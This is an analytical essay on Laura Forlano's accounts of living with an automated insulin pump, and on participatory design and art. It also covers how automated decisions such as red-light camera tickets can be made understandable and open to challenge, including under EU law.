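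One careful record can establish that a harm is possible and show how it comes about. It can also explain a statistic. A Stanford patient might tick a box for "sensor issues", and Forlano's log for 7 July shows what a day of them is like. But her record can't show how many people have such days, or whether the pump caused her depression. She came to believe that she was "sleeping like a sensor", in short stretches that matched the machine's, but testing that impression would take sleep recordings. In *Data Rituals* she lists her advantages, among them tenure, health insurance, a supportive husband and an apartment five minutes' walk from her specialist. People without these would probably have found the same faults harder to cope with. She had also spent years studying how infrastructure fails, and may have noticed things that other users would have ignored.

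### Turning private errors into public problems

Forlano borrows the idea of an "algorithmic error" from Mike Ananny, a communication scholar at the University of Southern California. In *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*, Ananny (2022) argues that people make public problems rather than simply find them. Whoever examines a system has to decide how much of it to look at, and that decision affects what they count as the error and whom they expect to fix it. In his account, an error becomes a public problem when people come to see it as something they can't opt out of, that has shared consequences and needs collective action.

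Ananny's example comes from a task force at his own university, whose exam-monitoring software was worse at detecting the faces of students with dark skin. The vendor suggested that those students shine a light on themselves and keep their heads still, which left them to manage the error. The vendor also promised an update, but would not let the university have the improvement independently verified. The task force could trace the error to the training data, to the assumption that every student has a quiet room, or to the large classes that made automated monitoring attractive. The university stopped using the software because it was unreliable. Ananny thinks this was right but incomplete, because the large classes and the plagiarism detectors stayed in place.

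The pump fits this account fairly well. When one patient wakes at four to calibrate a sensor, it is a private nuisance, and the usual advice is to calibrate before bed. If a third of a clinic's patients have the same complaint, it becomes evidence about the product. Forlano argues that small errors accumulate into "microviolence", a slow and exhausting everyday harm. The word suggests an attacker, which doesn't suit a reminder that helps keep someone alive, but her point about accumulation is sound. Safety reports record single serious events, so none of the alarms on 7 July would have qualified on its own.

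Accountability here means having to justify a system's conduct to people who can impose consequences, and it was mostly Forlano who was held accountable. She had to keep the readings in range and the sensor working. She cites Rebecca Monteleone, a disability scholar, who describes a "double bind" in which society holds disabled people responsible for managing their conditions while dismissing what they know from experience. Medtronic had to answer to the FDA for severe lows, but nobody held it accountable for the system's effect on her sleep.

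Forlano is less helpful on who should answer when the pump fails. She complains that people spend a lot of time working out whom to blame "for liability reasons", and says that failure is the norm for humans and machines alike. That may be true, but a company could use it as an excuse. Ananny's approach is more demanding, because he wants people to distinguish causes, harms, responsibilities and remedies each time a system fails. With the pump, that would mean asking Medtronic about the calibration schedule, the clinic about the 80 threshold, and the FDA about what the trial left out.

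### From the pump to AI

Forlano describes her pump as an AI system and calls devices like it "canaries in the coal mine" for the rest of AI. The label fits the 670G only loosely, because its controller used a method much older than machine learning. Her lessons about upkeep and thresholds still apply to learning systems, which also need people to supply data, correct mistakes and decide when a score should trigger an action. She asks her readers who is doing that work for the AI they use. Forlano both did the work for her pump and benefited from it, so she could weigh the lost sleep against the lows she no longer had, whereas someone who labels data for a company's chatbot may never benefit from it.

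In *Cyborg*, Forlano and Glabau propose studying AI through critical data studies, a field that examines the social conditions in which people produce and use data. The 2026 essay condenses this into a list of invented spellings, such as "LAIbor" and "ContextuAI", that each point to something talk of intelligence leaves out. She also follows the anthropologist Nick Seaver in treating AI as culture, not merely a tool, so that it affects even people who never use it. She therefore doubts that "AI refusal" is possible while companies put AI into every product they can.

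Patients using Medtronic's 670G insulin pump could refuse its automation, and many did, because the company had included a Manual Mode. They still needed insulin, and could not easily do without the few companies that make pumps. Their ability to refuse the automation depended on the manufacturer's decision, and a regulator or a large buyer could require a similar option in other automated systems.

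Forlano ends the essay by saying that the question for designers is "what we as humans want to become with technology", rather than what AI will become, much less what corporations want it to become. Her "we" includes people who want different things. Some of the Stanford patients put up with the sensor to get more hours in range, while others decided it was not worth the trouble.

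## Can design make automated decisions understandable and open to challenge?

A patient who disliked the 670G's automation could switch it off, but drivers can't do that with a red-light camera, so they depend on being able to understand and dispute its decisions. Forlano has proposed several ways for designers to help. They can make a system legible by presenting it so that the people it affects understand what it does and why. Making a system contestable is harder, because people need a way to challenge it that has a real chance of changing the decision or the rule.

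Imagine a Chicago driver who gets a $100 red-light ticket in the summer of 2014, with a recorded yellow light of 2.9 seconds. She could dispute the decision by arguing that her car had already crossed the stop line, or the rule by arguing that the city shouldn't fine anyone after a yellow light that short.

### Lego cities and design friction

Forlano ran the Designing Policy project in 2012 and 2013 with Anijo Mathew, a colleague at the Institute of Design, and they held workshops in Chicago, New York and Boston. *From Design Fiction to Design Friction* (Forlano and Mathew, 2014) lists three aims: to open the "black box" of urban technology and reveal its politics, to move the discussion from present problems to possible futures, and to try out methods such as visual prototypes. The project combined participatory design, in which the people who will use or be affected by a technology help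 shape it, with speculative design, in which people make objects or scenarios of possible futures to provoke discussion.

The Institute of Design's *Designing Policy Toolkit* describes how the five-hour workshops ran. About thirty people came to each, including policymakers, business leaders, technologists, activists and academics. In groups of five or six, they chose a neighbourhood and mapped where people spent time there. The organisers then gave each group a card naming one value, such as romance, serenity, telepathy or "invisible". They left out the usual smart-city values, such as privacy and efficiency, because they thought less obvious ones would start a livelier conversation. The groups spent two hours imagining the city at least 25 to 30 years ahead and making a prototype, which could be an interactive scenario, a layered map or a Lego model. In the last hour, they presented their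 prototypes and critiqued one another's, starting with what they liked.

One Chicago group got the card "borderless". In *Designing Policy*, Forlano thought it suited a city where a river cuts off the business district and transport routes have segregated neighbourhoods, but she doesn't describe what the group built. About 100 people took part across the three cities, and she reports no change in any city's policy. The project printed more than 500 copies of the toolkit and had distributed about half of them when she wrote. Boston's Office of New Urban Mechanics asked for 20.

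Forlano and Mathew chose not to survey or interview the participants because they wanted to treat them as peers rather than research subjects. As a result, nobody knows whether any of the policymakers did anything differently afterwards. The organisers could have asked participants to help write a short follow-up six months later, which would still have treated them as peers.

The project's main idea is "design friction", Forlano and Mathew's term for conflict and disagreement that advances a discussion of technology when people work through it by making things. Suppose the driver with the ticket had sat at a Lego model of the street with someone who crosses the real one on foot every day. They would have had to agree on how long the yellow light should last, which Chicago's transportation department had decided on its own, or at least find out why they couldn't agree. The toolkit describes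 its methods as "consensus-forming", but Forlano's account draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe to argue that bringing disagreements into the open may matter more than resolving them. Bringing them into the open is the more realistic aim with fines, since some people pay them and others mainly benefit from slower traffic.

But the workshops opened the black box only slightly. Their timetable included no time for examining a real contract, threshold or data set, and according to the toolkit, participants looked decades ahead in order to set aside everyday constraints. The contract and the schedule of fines are among those constraints. A workshop could have helped the driver see that somebody chooses the length of a yellow light, but she would not have learned who chose 2.9 seconds, and nobody there would have had to answer her. She might also have been unable to attend. Forlano acknowledges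 that many people can't leave work for half a day, can't afford the fare or don't feel educated enough to take part, and suggests paying participants or working with advocacy groups.

### Participation as work, consultation and justice

Forlano was more wary of such events by the time she co-wrote a paper on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by people. The paper, *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020), warns against "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves the public for show, or exploits what people contribute, without giving them real influence.

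They point out that much participation is already work. People label images for low pay, prove they are human by sorting photographs for reCAPTCHA, and supply traffic data whenever they use Google Maps, often without knowing it. Citing Forlano, they also count the stress and lost sleep of living with a medical device as work. A driver who spends a morning at a hearing because of a faulty sensor could make a similar complaint, since she is checking the city's equipment without pay.

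Participation as consultation means short projects in which experts ask people for their views and then leave, while participation as justice means long-term partnerships in which designers work with people instead of for them and both sides benefit. By these definitions, Designing Policy was consultation. The paper warns that once a city requires workshops before it approves a project, experts may hold them and ignore what people say. No approval depended on Forlano's workshops, so they ran little risk of this but also had little leverage.

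Sloane and colleagues think local participation conflicts with the way technology companies grow. A product "scales" when a company can sell it in new places without its costs rising in proportion. But data reflect the setting they came from, and consulting people properly in each new setting costs money every time. So a company may consult people while developing a product and then sell it in places where it has consulted nobody.

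The conflict is less severe for Chicago's cameras than this suggests. A vendor can sell the same camera to fifty cities and still let each set its own minimum yellow light duration, as Chicago did when it gave Redflex and Xerox different minimums. Residents could debate that setting without anyone redesigning the camera. Local control is much harder when a company has built the disputed choice into a model it trained once for every customer.

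The paper recommends that companies recognise participation as work by asking for consent, offering alternatives and paying people. It also says they should design each consultation for its setting, document it, and ensure that any partnership they describe as justice is genuine and long-term. The paper proposes a searchable database of design failures, especially failed attempts at participation, with links to issues such as racial and class inequality. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) presents a related resource, an open repository of 131 participatory AI projects drawn from public documents. Such a repository will probably miss many failures, because organisations have little reason to publicise consultations they ignored.

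Sloane and colleagues partly doubt their own third recommendation, writing that it "appears impossible" to make just machine-learning products in a capitalist setting, which leaves a company little reason to try. One of their examples suggests a different approach. Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn took their objections to their landlord's plan for facial recognition at the entrances to the state housing regulator, and the landlord dropped the plan in 2019. The tenants had influence because they were organised and could complain to a regulator.

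Later research has mostly supported the paper's concerns. For *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who bring the public into machine-learning projects. The interviewees usually prioritized a system's intended users, such as doctors with a diagnostic tool, and found it harder to involve other people the system affects, such as patients. A red-light camera's users are the city and its contractors, so a project meant to involve the public could easily leave out drivers. The findings probably make the field look better than it is, because Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for successful projects and did not interview the members of the public who took part.

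*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) cites a review which found that many papers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. *Participatory AI* (2025) favours the Scandinavian tradition of designing technology with workers, but concedes that participation may not be enough when one side has far more power, and suggests that communities may then need tools for resisting a system. Forlano still holds a modest version of her early hopes. In her 2026 essay, she repeats that participation is "not a design fix" but calls it essential for raising different questions, and says the people most affected should lead the development of AI.

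### Alarms as art

Forlano has also turned her pump's alarm history into performance, textiles and sculpture. In the four-and-a-half-minute *Data Performance*, she reads out alerts from July 2019 like an enthusiastic AI assistant and occasionally comments in her own voice. The script calls for a "super happy" tone when the pump loses its sensor signal, and for more stress on "Alert on low" the second time. She performed it in a keynote at a design research conference in Taipei in December 2025. Forlano has also been working with the textile artist Sasha de Koninck on a blue and orange blanket, digitally knitted from the same data, that includes the words "Calibrate Now" and "Alert on Low".

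Itziar Barrio, an artist in New York, made the sculptures and showed them in 2023 at the Smack Mellon gallery in Brooklyn. In *A Demon that Slips into Your Telescopes while You're Dead Tired*, Barrio lists the materials of one, *Calibrate now*, as concrete, spandex, a motor, a custom circuit board, LED lights, electrical pipes and "Laura Forlano's insulin pump alert data". According to Smack Mellon's *did not feel low, was sleeping*, Barrio programmed some of the sculptures with the alerts and Forlano's notes on them, and their movements subtly mimic a human body. That title, which the exhibition took from one of the sculptures, sums up well the conflict between what Forlano felt and what her pump's alarm reported. In *From Data Doubles to Data Demons*, Forlano and Barrio treat the data as labour, material and relations, and argue that people and technologies are both disabled.

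These works help an audience understand the burden of the alarms within minutes. A table of glucose readings can't convey what it is like to hear the same cheerful alert three times before breakfast. But the works don't explain how the pump calculated a dose or why 79 set off an alarm and 80 did not. They also give patients no new way to change the dose or the alarm threshold, unless the audience includes someone who designs or regulates pumps.

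Forlano writes that she has responded to living with machines by moving away from "rational arguments and explanations" and towards performance and bodily experience. Regulators and courts can't do the same. The FDA has to know how many patients a fault affects and how badly, and the company has to be able to answer the evidence against it. A performance that picks out samples and stresses certain words is hard to answer as evidence, and a sculpture of the ticket would not help the driver at a hearing.

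Her practice is less opposed to argument than that sentence suggests. The same essay counts and categorises the pump's alerts, and describes both the transcribed data and the creative works as evidence. Art may persuade people that lost sleep is worth measuring, but somebody still has to measure it. The log behind the blanket could support a complaint to the FDA, and it would carry more weight alongside logs from other patients. Forlano could start with T1D/sign, a group for scholars, designers and artists that she founded in 2024 and that now has more than thirty members in five countries.

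### Why seeing is not enough

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that people who can see inside a system do not necessarily understand it or have power over it. Disclosure may change nothing if nobody has to respond, and it can leave individuals with the burden of finding and pursuing faults. Inspecting one component can also mislead people when the problem lies in how software, staff and institutions work together.

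This is a serious problem for Forlano's proposals, since most of them aim to make systems visible. The driver's record already shows the 2.9-second yellow light, but not that the cut-off used to be 3.0 or that tens of thousands of other people have received tickets like hers. Even if she knew this, she couldn't change the cut-off.

But Chicago did go back to 3.0 seconds, after reporters, judges and the inspector general had spent months drawing attention to short yellow lights. Visibility helped because some of the people who saw the problem could publish it, dismiss a case or demand an answer. Ananny and Crawford's objection is therefore a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but disclosure can still be useful. A workshop or a performance could also help if its organisers took the results to a body with the power to act.

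### Building in a way to object

Researchers on "contestable AI" try to build that power into the system. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes contestable systems as open and responsive to dispute throughout their life, with a continuing exchange between the people who run them and the people subject to them. Like Forlano, the paper draws on Mouffe, and it suggests that designers think of the system as an "Agonistic Arena", a place for legitimate conflict.

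*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) defines the task more narrowly. It separates contesting a decision, when a person thinks it is wrong, from "recourse", when she accepts it as correct and wants to know how to get a different result. Many explanations of automated decisions are better suited to recourse. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for the result to change. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that engineers can produce one without examining how the system works internally. It might tell the driver that she would have escaped a fine if the recorded yellow light had been 2.8 seconds. She would then know about the threshold, but not whether it was reasonable.

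*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes testing an appeal by whether a person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial second look, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. It adds that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, and that their decisions should have a visible path to changes in policy. Chicago's hearings met part of this test, since the driver had a good chance of winning if she got a judge who objected to short yellow lights. But no procedure required a review of the threshold after repeated dismissals. A contestable design could have required the transportation department to review any setting that judges rejected more than a certain number of times.

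Outside audits are better at finding faults that can't be seen from a single ticket, such as the drop in trigger speed at 119th and Halsted, provided the city keeps its records. An auditor asked to check only whether each car had run the light would probably have upheld our driver's ticket without considering whether 2.9 seconds was a fair cut-off. Audits also need someone who is required to respond to them, because an inspector general's recommendation alone does not get a fine refunded.

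### Legal rights in the European Union

Suppose the driver received the same ticket in a European city. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision about them. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

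Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The rules for other high-risk systems follow in 2028. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was not postponed, so it has formally applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed sections, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

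Even then, the driver would probably gain nothing from it. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which fairly describes a camera with a fixed trigger speed and a fixed minimum yellow-light time. A newer camera that used machine learning to spot drivers on their phones might count as AI, but its use would still have to be listed in Annex III.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and does not depend on whether a system counts as AI. Article 22 restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation makes solely by automated means. Depending on the legal basis for the decision, either people can request human intervention and contest the result, or the law authorising the decision must provide other safeguards. A city with Chicago's procedure would argue that its decision was not solely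 automated because two employees had looked at the ticket. But those employees had no authority over the threshold, so their review could deprive the driver of a legal protection without giving her anyone to argue with. If the police issued the ticket, a separate EU directive might apply instead.

The GDPR is more useful to people when a company keeps its formula secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

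These rights mostly help one person to understand or challenge one decision. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes a right that would also cover the rule behind the decision. It argues that participation feels tokenistic to people when it begins after officials have fixed a system's objectives and data, so in cities it should start with commissioning and procurement. Residents would have enforceable standing to take part, instead of an optional invitation. In Chicago, they could have questioned the 2.9-second cut-off when the city was writing its instructions for Xerox, before anyone got a ticket. A workshop like Forlano's would be more useful at that stage, provided it dealt with the actual contract and the city had to give reasons for rejecting residents' proposals.
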